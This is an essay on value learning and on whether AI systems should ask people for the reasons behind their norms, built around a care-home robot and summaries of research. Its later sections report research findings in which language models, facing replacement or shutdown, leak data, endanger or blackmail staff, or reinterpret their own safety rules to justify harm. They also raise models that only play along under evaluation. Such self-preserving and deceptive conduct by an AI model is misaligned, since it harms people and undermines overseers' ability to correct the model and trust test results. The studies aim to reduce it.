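# When an AI should ask people for the reasons behind their norms

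## Norms, reasons and the machines that learn from people

Value learning is the branch of AI research that tries to get machines to infer what people want, or think is right, from their behaviour, choices or words, so that programmers do not have to specify it all by hand. Much of what such a machine has to learn is norms, the mostly unwritten expectations of a household, workplace or country about what people there may or must do. A machine can often work out which norms people follow by watching them. It is harder to see why people follow them, and the obvious way to find out is to ask.

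A robot that carries linen and tea trolleys around a care home sees the staff shut a corridor door every evening and keep it shut until morning. They may do this because the kitchen on the far side is noisy and the residents want to sleep, because one resident wanders at night and they are afraid she will reach the stairs, or simply out of habit. On an ordinary evening the robot does not need to know the reason, since it can copy the staff and shut the door behind it. But if the kitchen closes for a week, the resident moves out, or someone wants air during a heatwave, whether the door should stay shut depends on why the staff have been shutting it.

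*NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) opens with almost the same scene. A new care home worker has to learn where to walk, when to change the television channel and how residents line up for snacks, mostly by watching others and noticing reprimands. A care robot there has the same task.

### What counts as a norm

A norm is a shared expectation about what people may or must do in a situation, and people usually show disapproval when someone breaks it. Malle, Bello and Scheutz (2019), in *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence*, define a norm more strictly as an instruction to do or not do something in a certain context, which enough people in the community both follow and demand that others follow. This demand separates a norm from a popular preference. People in a café expect each other to queue, but many put milk in their coffee without expecting anyone else to.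 The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) gives the similar example of tooth-brushing, which people do every morning and would keep doing whatever their neighbours did.

The care-home door may not involve a norm at all. If the staff shut it out of habit and nobody would object to finding it open, the robot has seen only a regularity. Bicchieri (2016), in *Diagnosing Norms*, warns that a custom, which each person follows because it suits them, can look the same from outside as a practice that people follow because others do.

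Researchers disagree about how central punishment is to norms. Li and colleagues define a norm as a division of behaviour into permissible and impermissible, backed by observable sanctions. Malle and colleagues object that a community might follow a norm so faithfully that nobody ever had to punish a breach, and it would still be a norm. Their objection seems right, and it matters in practice because a newcomer can't learn a norm from reprimands if nobody breaks it.

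Norms also differ from values such as fairness or dignity, which bear on many kinds of action in many settings. When Malle and colleagues asked people which prescriptions applied in everyday scenes (a boardroom, a jogging path), 95% of the norms they named belonged to only one scene. A machine that has learned a list of norms may therefore have little guidance in a new setting. Reasons are attractive mainly because they can carry over from familiar settings to new ones. If a robot learns that the staff shut the door to keep a confused resident from harm, it has also learned something about the garden gate, even if it has never seen anybody touch the gate.

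### What an answer to "why" can report

Suppose the robot asks, and a carer answers. The answer could report any of four things, and people seldom announce which one they mean:

- The carer may give the norm's purpose: a resident wanders at night, and the shut door keeps her away from the stairs.
- The carer may give its historical origin. An inspector asked for it years ago, say, after an accident that none of the present staff remember.
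- The carer may give a personal motive, for instance that the night manager tells people off when they leave it open.
- Or the carer may describe a plain convention. The evening shift shuts the door to show the night shift that the medicine round is over, and a card on the handle would do just as well.

All four could be true of the same door. For value learning, the reason behind a norm is the purpose or value that people believe the norm serves, though they may be mistaken.

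When a norm serves a purpose, that purpose is generally not why the norm emerged, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on social norms, and many norms persist even though they are inefficient or widely unpopular. A norm's purpose can also differ from a person's motive for following it. Philosophers distinguish between a reason that favours an action and the reason that actually moves someone to act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* illustrates the difference with a tax on sugary drinks. The tax might reduce child obesity, which would be a reason in its favour, but the ministers introduce it because they own shares in a firm that sells low-sugar drinks. A carer who shuts the door to avoid a scolding likewise acts on a motive that is separate from the norm's purpose, and knowing that motive doesn't help the robot decide what to do about the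 garden gate.

Conventions need separate treatment because the search for a deeper purpose behind them soon ends. *Convention for One Thought* (2026) summarises the tradition that the philosopher David Lewis began in 1969, in which a convention is an arbitrary pattern of behaviour that solves a coordination problem within a group. The usual example is driving on one side of the road. Bicchieri recalls that Swedish traffic switched from the left to the right on 3 September 1967, and that the change went smoothly, presumably because nobody wanted to stay on the left once everyone expected the others to be on the right. A Swede who says she drives on the right because everyone else does has given a complete answer. The purpose, avoiding collisions, requires drivers to agree on a side but doesn't favour either one. A habit differs from a convention because a person can keep it up without caring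 what anybody else does. Communities also enforce some norms that have no discernible direct effect on anyone's welfare, which researchers call silly rules.

People's reasons for a practice can affect what would change it. In an example from Bicchieri, two groups follow what looks like the same practice of marrying off their daughters at puberty. Members of the first group believe that their religion commands it. Members of the second share many of the first group's other beliefs, about a girl's safety and the family's honour, but not the religious one. Safe schools and payments to parents might shift the practice in the second group, while the religious belief would be a much bigger obstacle in the first, a difference that an observer could not predict from the marriages alone.

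### Learning values from behaviour

A reward function is a rule that gives each outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes a person prefers. Engineers like it because a machine can search for the actions that lead to high numbers. But a good reward function is difficult to write by hand. A designer who gives the care-home robot points for a shut door may get a robot that shuts it in front of a resident on her way to the bathroom.

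Inverse reinforcement learning is one way round this. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and finds behaviour that scores well on it, whereas the inverse method starts from the behaviour and looks for a reward function that would explain it. The problem is that several reward functions can explain the same behaviour. In the corridor, one function might give points for quiet, another for the safety of the resident who wanders, and a third for a shut door at night. On an ordinary evening, shutting the door is the best thing to do under all three.

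A sensible design therefore has the machine consider several hypotheses at once and assign each a probability. When something happens, the machine uses Bayes' rule to raise the probability of the hypotheses under which that event was more likely. Suppose the resident who wanders spends a week in hospital and the staff go on shutting the door. That would be surprising if she were the only reason for shutting it, so the robot assigns more probability to noise and habit. Another ordinary evening would not change the probabilities, because every hypothesis predicted it equally well.

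*Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan, 2024) applies this idea to norms. In the paper, a newcomer assumes that most people comply with a shared set of norms while pursuing their own desires, and it infers those norms from the compliance and violations it observes. A carer's answer to a question can enter the same calculation as evidence, since it is more probable under some hypotheses than under others. Some researchers go further and model the whole exchange as an assistance game, in which the human and the machine share the human's reward function but only the human knows what it is.

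Some researchers dispute that a reward or utility function models human preferences well. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) describes this as a common assumption of the field and cites several critics. Hadfield (2025), in *Alignment is social*, would rather have AI systems fit into a society's changing norms than have engineers extract people's preferences or values and embed them in a machine.

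Rohin Shah makes a related distinction between following norms and learning values. His essay series *Value Learning* describes ambitious value learning, which aims to give an AI the correct utility function, a complete account of which outcomes are better than which. Norms are a more modest target. They mostly concern what not to do, they leave many acceptable actions open, and they belong to groups, so the learner does not have to combine the wishes of separate individuals. Shah argues for aiming at norms because ordinary AI research will keep teaching machines what to do, while catastrophes come from machines that do not know what not to do. People also clearly learn their society's norms, which is some evidence that the problem can be solved. He thinks following norms might be enough to avoid catastrophe, though it would not by itself produce a machine that shares human values.

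A standing worry about this proposal is that a capable machine with a strong goal and a list of prohibitions will tend to find the nearest course of action that the list leaves out. The care-home robot could keep the door shut all night and take its rattling trolley past the bedrooms by the other corridor. It would break no norm it had observed, but if the staff shut the door to keep out noise, it would defeat their purpose. Asking for reasons therefore doesn't fit neatly on either side of Shah's line between norms and values, because the machine starts with a norm and tries to recover a small part of the value behind it, without trying to learn everything that people care about.

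### Three kinds of question

"Asking" covers several activities, and evidence about one does not automatically apply to the others.

A clarifying question is about what a person meant or wants in the current task. For example, when a carer tells a robot to take the trolley to the lounge, it might ask whether she means the upstairs or downstairs lounge. A permission question is about whether a particular action is allowed now, such as "May I leave this door open while I bring the trolleys through?" A reason question is about why people follow a norm or prefer an option, such as "Why do you shut this door in the evening?"

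Asking for permission is quick and settles the immediate case, but a "no" tonight leaves the robot unsure about tomorrow, when it may have to ask again. If the robot asks for the reason instead and the carer says "because of the noise", it still has to work out for itself whether a trolley with rubber wheels may go through, and it may get that wrong. But it can also apply that reason on evenings when the kitchen is closed or nobody is around to ask.

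### Whether to ask, and whether the answer helps

Anyone who builds such a system must decide whether it should ask people for the reason behind a norm or instead keep watching, ask for permission or play safe. They also need to know whether the answer would improve its behaviour in cases it has not seen. If a robot would shut the door whatever the carer said, it gains nothing tonight by asking. It might still gain a good deal next month, but only if it can work out the right conduct from the carer's words.

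Most experiments study one part of this process and hold the rest fixed. In NormGym, a test built by Li and colleagues, a newcomer to a simulated café or shop has to discover a hidden norm from other agents' behaviour and from public penalties, and cannot ask anyone about it. The best model, Claude Opus 5, completed its tasks without violating the norm in 55.3% of test episodes. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 44.0%, and in 90.7% when the researchers told it the norm. The experiment cannot show what a reason would have added, because Li and colleagues deliberately made the norms arbitrary so that models could not rely on ones they already knew.

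In *Reading the Room*, Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026) likewise limit their newcomer to observing and taking part. It joins a group of AI agents that debate exam questions. When it breaks the group's norm, the others refuse to share their solutions and don't tell it what it did wrong. Wynn and colleagues model this on human life, where sanctions such as silence or avoidance often don't make explicit which rule somebody broke. They write that alignment research has largely overlooked the learning of community norms. Hadfield co-authored both studies.

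Other systems do learn from what people tell them, but they mainly learn what the norm is. Olson and Forbus (2022), in *Learning Norms via Natural Language Teachings*, built a program that reads sentences such as "You should not eat on the bus" and turns each into a record. The record has fields for the behaviour, the context, how permissible the behaviour is and how common it is, but none for the reason. SocialBot, the chat assistant in *Reasoning and Planning with Dynamically Changing Norms* (2026), takes users' instructions about which of their likes it must share with others, and applies them when a colleague asks. In *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence*, Malle, Bello and Scheutz do want machines to request advice "when necessary", but they give no rule for when that is.

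Little research looks directly at machines asking people for the reasons behind their norms. Arnold and Scheutz, in *Understanding the spirit of a norm*, found that no earlier proposal in machine ethics had tried to capture a norm's spirit, the part that a rigid reading of the rule misses. Olson (2025), in *A Formal Theory of Norms*, complains that Google Assistant does not yet know "that, or why" it should not read out the weather while its user is asleep. Nearly all the experimental work has been on how machines learn what the norms are. Much of the evidence on how they could learn the reasons has to come from neighbouring research, on clarifying questions and on machines that ask people which of two options they prefer, and applying those results to norms takes some argument.

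## What a system can learn by watching

A robot can work out many of people's norms just by watching them. It needs a list of possible rules, a way to predict how people would behave under each one, and a way to revise its confidence in the rules as it watches. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's learner, the newcomer that assumes everybody shares the same norms, has all three, and its successes and mistakes show what a system can learn from observation.

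### From behaviour to a rule

The learner is in a simulated orchard where agents earn points by eating apples. The apples grow back more slowly as the nearby river gets dirty, so the group does better if an agent cleans the river. Parts of the orchard belong to particular agents, but nothing physically stops others from entering.

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan gave the learner 68 candidate rules. Some prohibit an action, such as stepping onto a square that holds an apple and belongs to someone else. Others are obligations with a trigger and a deadline. For example, a cleaner who finds the river more than 30% dirty must clean it within 20 steps. The learner initially gives each candidate a probability of 5%.

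Then it watches. For every action it sees, it compares how probable that action would be if the rule were in force with how probable it would be otherwise, and updates by Bayes' rule:

new odds = old odds × (probability of the action if the rule holds ÷ probability of the action if it does not)

To get these probabilities, the learner works out how many points each action would bring the other agent, subtracts a penalty for any breach, and assumes that agents usually, but not always, choose the better action. An apple adds one point and a breach subtracts one. In a simplified example that looks only one step ahead, an agent is standing next to a neighbour's apple. Without a property rule, it would take the apple about 73% of the time and walk past 27% of the time. With the rule, the penalty cancels the gain, so it would walk past half the time. Seeing it walk past multiplies the odds that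 the rule exists by about 1.9, which raises the learner's confidence in the rule from 5% to 9%. Ten such sightings in a row raise it above 95%, the level at which the learner starts to obey. If the agent takes the apple instead, confidence falls from 5% to about 3.5%.

The evidence here comes from a conflict between what the agent wants and what the rule allows. If there were no apple on the square, the agent would have little reason to go there, so the learner would find out almost nothing from seeing it stay away.

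In the main test, the learner picked up most of five rules by watching three experienced agents follow them for 300 steps, whereas earlier methods that learn by trial and error needed millions of steps. The learner did worst on the farmer's duty to pay the cleaner in apples, where its confidence averaged only 0.4 at the end. The farmer had to run after the cleaner to pay, and the learner probably mistook a duty that was hard to fulfil for one that did not exist.

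It also learned rules that nobody was following. A quarter of the way through, it had accepted 25% of the real rules, and 47% of the rules it had accepted were real. By the end these figures were 83% and 32%, so longer watching had made its list more complete but less accurate. One false rule said not to move at all when the river was more than 55% dirty. The learner had never seen anyone move in those conditions because the cleaners never let the river get that dirty. Similarly, a care-home robot could conclude that staff must not take trolleys through the dining room at noon, when the trolleys are just all upstairs then.

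A learner also cannot find a rule that it has no way to represent. Kasenberg, Arnold and Scheutz (2018), in *Norms, Rewards, and the Intentional Stance*, simulated a robot that should care for a patient from the moment the patient consents until the patient withdraws consent. The patient speaks only occasionally, so the right action depends on what they last said, perhaps many steps earlier. Standard inverse reinforcement learning, whose reward function depended only on the current moment, led to the wrong action on 30% to 70% of steps in each of 500 trials.

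An engineer could fix this by having the robot keep track of the patient's last word. Kasenberg and colleagues reply that knowing in advance which parts of the past will matter is almost the same as knowing the norm, so they prefer to search for rules written in a logic that can express "until". Their method can also find a rule that describes the behaviour of someone who follows no norm and is only pursuing rewards. They count this as an advantage because the rule may still predict what that person does, but it is a drawback for a robot that needs to know what people would object to.

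### What a reprimand adds

The orchard experiments involved no punishment, but real newcomers do see people being told off, and this changes what they should conclude from a breach. *Bayesian Inference of Social Norms as Shared Constraints on Behavior* (2019) models how people reason about such scenes, using an actor who may break a possible norm and a judge who may respond. A breach on its own makes the norm less probable, since people mostly comply with the norms they have. If the judge then steps in, the norm becomes more probable again. However, the judge may correct the actor only to get the outcome they want. For example, a carer who shuts a door that a colleague left open may be enforcing a norm or may just be cold.

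Who does the punishing also matters. *What people learn from punishment* reports experiments in which people who were unsure about an act thought it more wrong after an authority punished it, and more wrong still if the punishment was harsh. The effect was much weaker when they had heard that the authority was not particularly concerned with justice. So a robot that sees the night manager scold someone needs to know whether the manager cares about justice to judge how much to infer from the scolding.

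### Why watching does not separate the reasons

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan point out that people can adapt norms to new circumstances by reasoning about what the norms are for, and that their own agents cannot. None of the 68 candidates includes a purpose, and adding purposes to the list would not be enough.

The care-home robot still couldn't tell whether the staff shut the door because of kitchen noise, because of the resident who wanders, or out of habit. All three reasons predict an ordinary evening equally well, so the fraction in the formula is one and the odds don't change. After a thousand ordinary evenings, the robot would be extremely confident about what the staff do but would have learned nothing about why they do it. Seeing someone scolded for leaving the door open would count against mere habit, but it wouldn't help the robot choose between noise and the resident, because a scolding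 is equally likely with either worry.

Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning have studied the same problem mathematically. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) separates harmless ambiguity from the kind that matters. Doubling every reward, for instance, is harmless because it changes no decision. Ambiguity matters when the observed behaviour is the best possible under several reward functions that really differ. The paper shows that a learner can remove this ambiguity by watching the same person in well-chosen other environments.

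Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, reach a similar result for people who tend towards better actions without always choosing the best one. Knowing exactly how someone behaves in one environment is not enough to determine their reward function, but knowing how they behave in sufficiently different environments determines it up to a constant. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) adds that the learner could instead watch one person in a single environment that changes over time, as long as the person adapts to the changes and what they want stays the same.

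In a care home, the useful changes are events that interrupt the routine:

| Event | If the reason is noise | If the reason is the resident who wanders | If it is only habit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary evening | Door shut | Door shut | Door shut |
| Kitchen closes for a week | Door open | Door shut | Door shut |
| Resident moves out | Door shut | Door open | Door shut |
| Evening fire drill | Door open, nobody watching it | Door open, someone by the stairs | Door open, nobody watching it |

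Watching the drill might reveal an explanation that was missing from the list. If the staff begin by checking that the door is shut, they may be shutting it every evening to hold back smoke. The drill would not show, however, whether the reason is noise or habit.

These mathematical results assume that people adjust their behaviour when circumstances change. Real staff might keep shutting the door for a month after the resident has left, and a robot that assumed they were perfect planners would conclude that she had never been the reason. To avoid that mistake, the robot needs a model of how people make errors and are slow to adjust, but many combinations of goals and errors can fit the same behaviour. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) shows that choosing the simplest combination does not solve this problem.

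The robot also has to wait for such events. It could leave the door open one evening to see what happens, but asking a carer is safer, because if the staff are worried about the stairs, the experiment could cause the accident they are trying to prevent.

### Rules with no purpose to find

Some norms are silly rules, which have no practical purpose. *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield, 2018) takes its main example of such rules from the Awá, a hunter-gatherer people in Brazil. Awá men spend four or more hours a day making and repairing arrows. They use only dark feathers, smoke every part over a grill and keep the arrows warm. On nine hunting trips in one season, they carried 402 arrows and used nine. The one man who makes longer arrows with bright feathers is mocked and does not socialize with the rest of the village. An AI system that learned arrow-making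 from the Awá might keep only the steps that help an arrow fly, which would break their norms.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues explain why a group might benefit from rules like these. In their model, members meet in pairs, and an outsider may break a rule at the expense of one of them. The outsider's choice depends on whether the other member, the bystander, punishes breaches. When the rule is important, the potential victim gains a point if the bystander is a punisher and loses a point if not. When the rule is silly, the victim has nothing at stake. Members do not know how many of the others are punishers, and they leave the group once they expect to lose by staying. Encounters over silly rules let them learn how common punishers are without risking points.

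The researchers simulated groups of 100 agents in which 60% were punishers, so staying was worthwhile, but the members had lost confidence in one another. When 90% of encounters concerned silly rules, about three quarters of the groups survived for 250 time steps, with around 50 members on average. Groups with fewer silly rules lost most of their members before they settled down, if they survived at all. When only 40% were punishers and members were better off leaving, the groups with many silly rules broke up sooner. The advantage depends on silly rules being easy to follow and enforce. If they are burdensome and members already know whom they can rely on, the rules only drive people away.

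*Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (2020) reports a related benefit for agents that learn by reinforcement. Silly rules can also arise unintentionally. When Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan put three learners together with no established norms to copy, the group often converged on pointless ones, such as not moving while facing east.

"There is no reason" can therefore be a true and useful answer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe two mistakes that a system will make if it cannot tell silly rules from important ones. It will expect both kinds to vary equally from place to place, although dress codes are much more likely to vary than rules against speeding. And when it cannot comply with everything, it will relax all the rules equally, although people would rather it gave up the silly ones first. Suppose a carer says there is no reason for laying the spoons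 on the left. The robot should keep laying them there in this home, should not expect the next home to do the same, and should leave the spoons if a resident falls.

But the robot should be slow to reach this conclusion by itself. A door that holds back smoke looks pointless until there is a fire. People may also give reasons for their own silly rules. The Awá associate bright feathers with spirits and ancestors, and fire with masculinity and divinity. They take their norms to serve these values, so the values count as reasons even though the colour of a feather doesn't affect anyone's material welfare.

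### How language models do as newcomers

The 50 norms in NormGym, the test by Li and colleagues, are all silly rules. Twelve restrict where agents may go, for example by forbidding everyone to leave by the left-hand door. Eleven restrict how agents move, for example by letting them move only on even-numbered turns. Sixteen set the shape of a queue, and eleven divide up doors, seats or floor space, often by the colour of an agent's shirt.

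The model enters a simulated café as a newcomer and spends 200 steps there with six to ten agents, at least one of which does not know the norm. Anyone who breaks the norm gets a red cross for one step. At each step, the model records its belief about the norm and its confidence in that belief. The researchers then freeze the belief and test the model in three new episodes in the café and three in an unfamiliar place, such as a library or a bank. The shortest route to the goal always breaks the norm, so a model cannot pass by luck. An episode counts as a joint success only if the model completes its task without breaking the norm.

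| Newcomer | Joint success, familiar layout | Joint success, new layout |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.3% | 51.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.0% | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.0% | 16.7% |
| Ministral 3 8B, the best of four small open models | 3.3% | 4.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with the norm in its instructions | 90.7% | 88.7% |
| Best human result on each of 25 norms | 88.0% | 88.0% |

Opus 5 completed 95.7% of the tasks on the familiar layout, so the tasks were not the obstacle. The two strongest models also applied what they had learned fairly well in new places. The human figure uses the best participant's result on each norm, so it shows that people can do the tasks, but not how well they do on average.

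Telling GPT-5.6 Sol what the norm was more than doubled its success. Because these norms have no purpose, the result doesn't show whether, or how much, it would help to know why people have a norm.

The models' beliefs improved most after they incurred a penalty themselves, less after they saw another agent incur one, and hardly at all after they saw others comply. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol inferred that agents must not move within six squares of someone from another group. It then saw other agents make 173 such moves without a penalty, but kept this belief until it incurred a penalty itself. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's learner would have lost confidence in that rule much earlier. The human participants reported relying mainly on watching others, or on both that and their own experience. A system that must break a norm to learn it is badly suited to a care home, where its first mistake may hurt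 someone.

Like the learner in the orchard, the models also inferred rules that did not exist. Of the separate rules in Opus 5's final beliefs, 43% had no basis in the actual norm. Training helped only a little. Li and colleagues trained a small model on some of the norms and tested it on others from the same family. Its joint success rose from zero to at most 13.7%, and it still learned almost nothing from other agents' behaviour. Norms would probably be harder to learn in real communities, because penalties in NormGym are immediate and visible to everyone, and the norms never change.

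In *Reading the Room*, the newcomer gets less information, since the other agents just answer "No response." when it breaks their norm. Wynn and colleagues found that a newcomer with only a memory of earlier debates mostly failed to learn the norm. It did better with an extra component that analyzed the others' messages and edited the newcomer's own to match. On average, the edited messages complied 61% of the time when the norm was to insert something like a symbol or fixed phrase, but only 17% of the time when it was to use a word an exact number of times.

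Wynn and colleagues then gave the other agents quirks that nobody enforced. The newcomer copied these along with the norm, and the versions of the newcomer that followed the norm best also copied the most quirks. Next, they limited answers to 200 words and gave the agents wordy quirks, such as opening with a sonnet. Children in comparable experiments copy fewer pointless actions when copying puts them at a disadvantage, but the models kept copying. The accuracy and compliance of Gemma 4 31B, the strongest model they tried in the extra component, both fell by more than half.

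Li and colleagues ran a similar check and got a milder result. They took eight norms that GPT-5.6 Sol had already mastered and gave all the other agents an irrelevant habit. The model still scored perfectly on six of the eight. It probably helped that the model found these norms easy and that the red crosses show who has broken the norm and when.

A robot will also meet many norms that it already knows but that nobody mentions. *NormAct* (Zhao, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested such norms in 550 simulated scenes. A model gets a picture from the robot's point of view and an everyday goal, then plans a series of actions. It can always reach the goal by following a norm or by breaking it, for example by crossing the road at the crosswalk or somewhere else. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro together reached the goal in 67.4% of trials but followed the norm in only 24.7%. Naming a broad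 category, such as traffic rules, raised compliance to 43.9%, and stating the rule raised it to 63.8%. Even then, many plans failed because the model gave up the goal to keep the norm or broke the norm to reach the goal.

The models' main difficulty was noticing that a norm applied. When Zhao and colleagues gave Gemini 3 Pro five general norms from a large database, its compliance rose only from 21.6% to 24.5%. When they instead gave it a written description of the relevant people and objects, without mentioning any norm, compliance reached 67.1%. People wrote those descriptions, so a robot would need some other way to pick out the same details. In some scenes, the robot should ask permission first. But if it doesn't notice that a bag on a chair belongs to someone, it won't ask whether it may move the bag, let alone why people would mind.

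## Whether knowing the reason improves behaviour in new cases

In NormGym, the norms served no purpose, so a model that knew a norm had nothing more to learn about it. At the care home, by contrast, a robot could state the staff's norm about the door perfectly and still not know what to do once the wandering resident has moved out.

### How a reason chooses between explanations

Several explanations fit what the robot has seen equally well. A carer's answer can distinguish between them, because it is far more likely if one explanation is true than if any of the others is.

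Suppose the robot starts by giving noise, the resident and habit a probability of one third each. It asks, and the carer says that a resident wanders at night. Suppose also that carers give this answer 80% of the time when it is the real reason, 5% of the time when the real reason is noise, and 10% of the time when there is only a habit, since people sometimes make up a reason for a habit. Because the three explanations started level, Bayes' rule reduces to a simple fraction:

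probability that the resident is the reason = 0.80 ÷ (0.80 + 0.05 + 0.10) ≈ 0.84

One sentence takes the robot from 33% to 84%. A thousand ordinary evenings would have left it at 33%.

The answer will matter only when the explanations imply different actions. Once the robot knows the reason for the rule about the door, it knows what the staff want to protect. To apply that reason to the garden gate, it also has to work out for itself that the gate opens onto a road and that the resident could get through it. If it can't, even a true reason won't help it much.

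Knowing a reason also carries a risk. A robot that only copies the staff will probably go on shutting the door after the resident has left, which is at worst a nuisance. But one that has learned they shut it because of her may start leaving it open. If the door also holds back smoke, the robot has removed a fire barrier because the answer it was given was true but incomplete. Experiments are therefore needed to find out whether reasons improve behaviour.

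### How people use a rule's purpose

People make this kind of inference routinely. In *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2022) asked people whether it was acceptable to jump a queue in various situations, in places such as a deli and an airport. Few people have learned a list of exceptions to queueing, yet the participants accepted some breaches and rejected others. The purpose of a queue, which is to share out turns fairly, could have guided them. A customer who jumps the queue just to get lunch sooner takes someone else's turn, but one who comes back to the counter for a missing spoon hardly does.

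In *When to Make Exceptions*, Jin, Levine and colleagues (2022) collected people's judgments on 148 cases about queues, other people's property and a summer camp pool, and tested how well language models predicted them. People were unlikely to have met the pool rule before. It bans children from cannonballing into the water because the splashes would ruin other children's artwork. In one case, a bee attacks a child, who needs to get into the water quickly. The researchers' best method had a model answer a series of questions before giving a verdict, including what the rule was for and who would be better or worse off. It beat seven existing models by 6.2 points on F1, a measure of accuracy that balances missed cases against false alarms.

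Since the model answered the question about purpose together with the questions about gains and losses, the result doesn't show how much the purpose contributed. The bee example suggests that a robot needs to know both the purpose and what people stand to gain or lose. The splash will ruin the artwork whether or not there is a bee, so the rule's purpose still counts against jumping in, but the danger to the child outweighs it. If the young artists had packed up and gone home, the purpose would have lapsed and nobody would lose anything. A robot that knew only the rule's purpose could work out that jumping in was fine after the artists left, but not that the danger to the child justified it while they were there.

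### One set of examples, two lessons

The robot's problem also arises with language models, on a much larger scale. A developer first trains a model to predict huge quantities of text, then fine-tunes it (trains it further) on a smaller set of conversations in which an assistant behaves well. Those conversations usually fit more than one principle, as the evenings in the corridor do.

Some developers also write a long document, called a model spec or a constitution, about how the model should behave. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such a document could determine which principle a model learns from its fine-tuning examples. Before fine-tuning, the researchers added a stage that trains the model on many artificial documents discussing the spec, including both what the model should do and why.

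For their simplest experiment, they wrote two specs with the same tastes in cheese, such as preferring cream cheese to Brie. One spec explained these tastes by a preference for affordable things, the other by a preference for American things. They trained two copies of Llama 3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, each on documents about a different spec. Then they fine-tuned both copies on the same conversations about cheese.

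The two copies generalized differently. The one whose documents attributed the tastes to affordability consistently preferred cheaper, more accessible things in art, transport and fashion, subjects that had not come up in the conversations. The other endorsed more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions.

To test whether the documents alone had taught the values, Li, Wichers and colleagues trained further copies of the model on the documents and on general conversations, but not on the cheese preferences. These copies generalized less well to the new subjects, so the examples contributed something, as one would expect if the model used the reason to interpret them. But the model's task was easy because the documents stated the broader value explicitly many times, whereas a robot told once about a wandering resident would have to infer more.

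### Tests of harmful behaviour

Li, Wichers and colleagues then tried the method on a problem that matters more for safety. In their test, a model handled a company's email and found messages showing that the company might replace it. It could prevent this by doing harm, such as leaking confidential information or endangering an employee. The fine-tuning conversations were much simpler, each with one user message and one reply. In the test, the model had to use tools and recognise the incentive to do harm without being told about it, and behaving well meant accepting its replacement.

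The spec for this experiment explained at length how fear of being shut down can undermine good judgment, and why a model with limited knowledge should distrust the idea that the end justifies the means. It also used Buddhist ideas about impermanence to encourage the model to be calm about its own end.

The table gives the average rate of harmful behaviour for two open models from the Chinese company Alibaba:

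| Model | Before training | Demonstrations with written-out reasoning | Documents about the spec, then demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 68% | 48% | 5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 54% | 14% | 7% |

Neither the documents nor the demonstrations alone came close to these last figures. The middle column shows the main rival method, in which the assistant in each training conversation writes out its reasoning before it replies, so that method also gives the model reasons, inside the examples.

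The researchers varied the number of demonstrations from 1,250 to 80,000 and kept the documents fixed at 41 million tokens (the word fragments in which developers measure text). On one of the models, Qwen3-32B, demonstrations with written-out reasoning eventually did as well as the combined method. Both ended near zero, so a harder test might still show a difference. On the same model, the combined method needed about a tenth as many demonstrations for a comparable result, although that comparison doesn't account for the added documents. Both methods supply reasons, so the narrowing gap doesn't support using examples without reasons. It suggests that, given enough examples, a model may learn as much from reasons inside them as from reasons in separate documents.

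It is also unclear what the models learned. In the comments on the forum version of *Model spec midtraining*, one of the researchers explains that the tests of harmful behaviour used models that had already learned to act as chat assistants. A reader worries that a model with some awareness of its situation might conclude that its developers want to see certain traits and decide to "play along for now". Researchers could not tell from a low rate of harm on a test whether a model had those traits or was playing along.

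### Reasons against more detailed rules

Documents about a spec contain more than reasons, so the fall from 68% to 5% doesn't show that the reasons caused it. Another experiment in the same work comes closer to isolating the effect of reasons, and it bears on an older disagreement. Some people expect a model that understands why a rule exists to work out the right thing to do where the rule gives no guidance. Others expect explicit, detailed rules to work better, because they cover more situations and because values may be too vague to constrain a model in unfamiliar ones.

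Li, Wichers and colleagues wrote three specs around the same five rules. The first contained only the rules, the second added the reasons for each rule, and the third split each rule into many subrules to match the length of the second. The researchers then trained the Qwen models on equal amounts of text for each spec.

Reasons and subrules both reduced harmful behaviour compared with the bare rules. The clearest difference was in what the researchers call policy misuse, where a model reinterprets its own safety rules to justify doing harm. For example, a care-home robot might lock a resident in her bedroom and cite its rule about keeping residents safe.

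| Spec | Policy misuse, Qwen2.5-32B | Policy misuse, Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Five bare rules | 20% | 6% |
| Rules with subrules | 12% | 2% |
| Rules with reasons | 2% | 0% |

Reasons probably help because they rule out readings that a rule's wording allows. "Keep residents safe" seems to permit locking bedrooms until somebody adds that safety is meant to let residents go about their lives. A subrule could also forbid this, but only if its author had thought of it.

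The advantage is modest on Qwen3-32B, where policy misuse was already rare. A robot that can ask questions would collect subrules by asking for permission each time it was in doubt. Asking for a reason is attractive because one short answer might replace many of these requests. The experiment doesn't test this, because its reasons were as long as its subrules, and a busy carer will usually offer neither a detailed explanation nor a detailed rulebook.

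### Good actions with and without deliberation

In fictional tests, Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) compared several ways of training this behaviour out of Claude Sonnet 4. They measured how often the model misbehaved across tests that tempted it to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Before this training, it misbehaved 22% of the time.

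They first tried training the model on conversations that closely resembled the tests. They generated about 10,000 and kept only those in which the assistant resisted the temptation. The rate fell only to 15%, even though every training example showed the right action.

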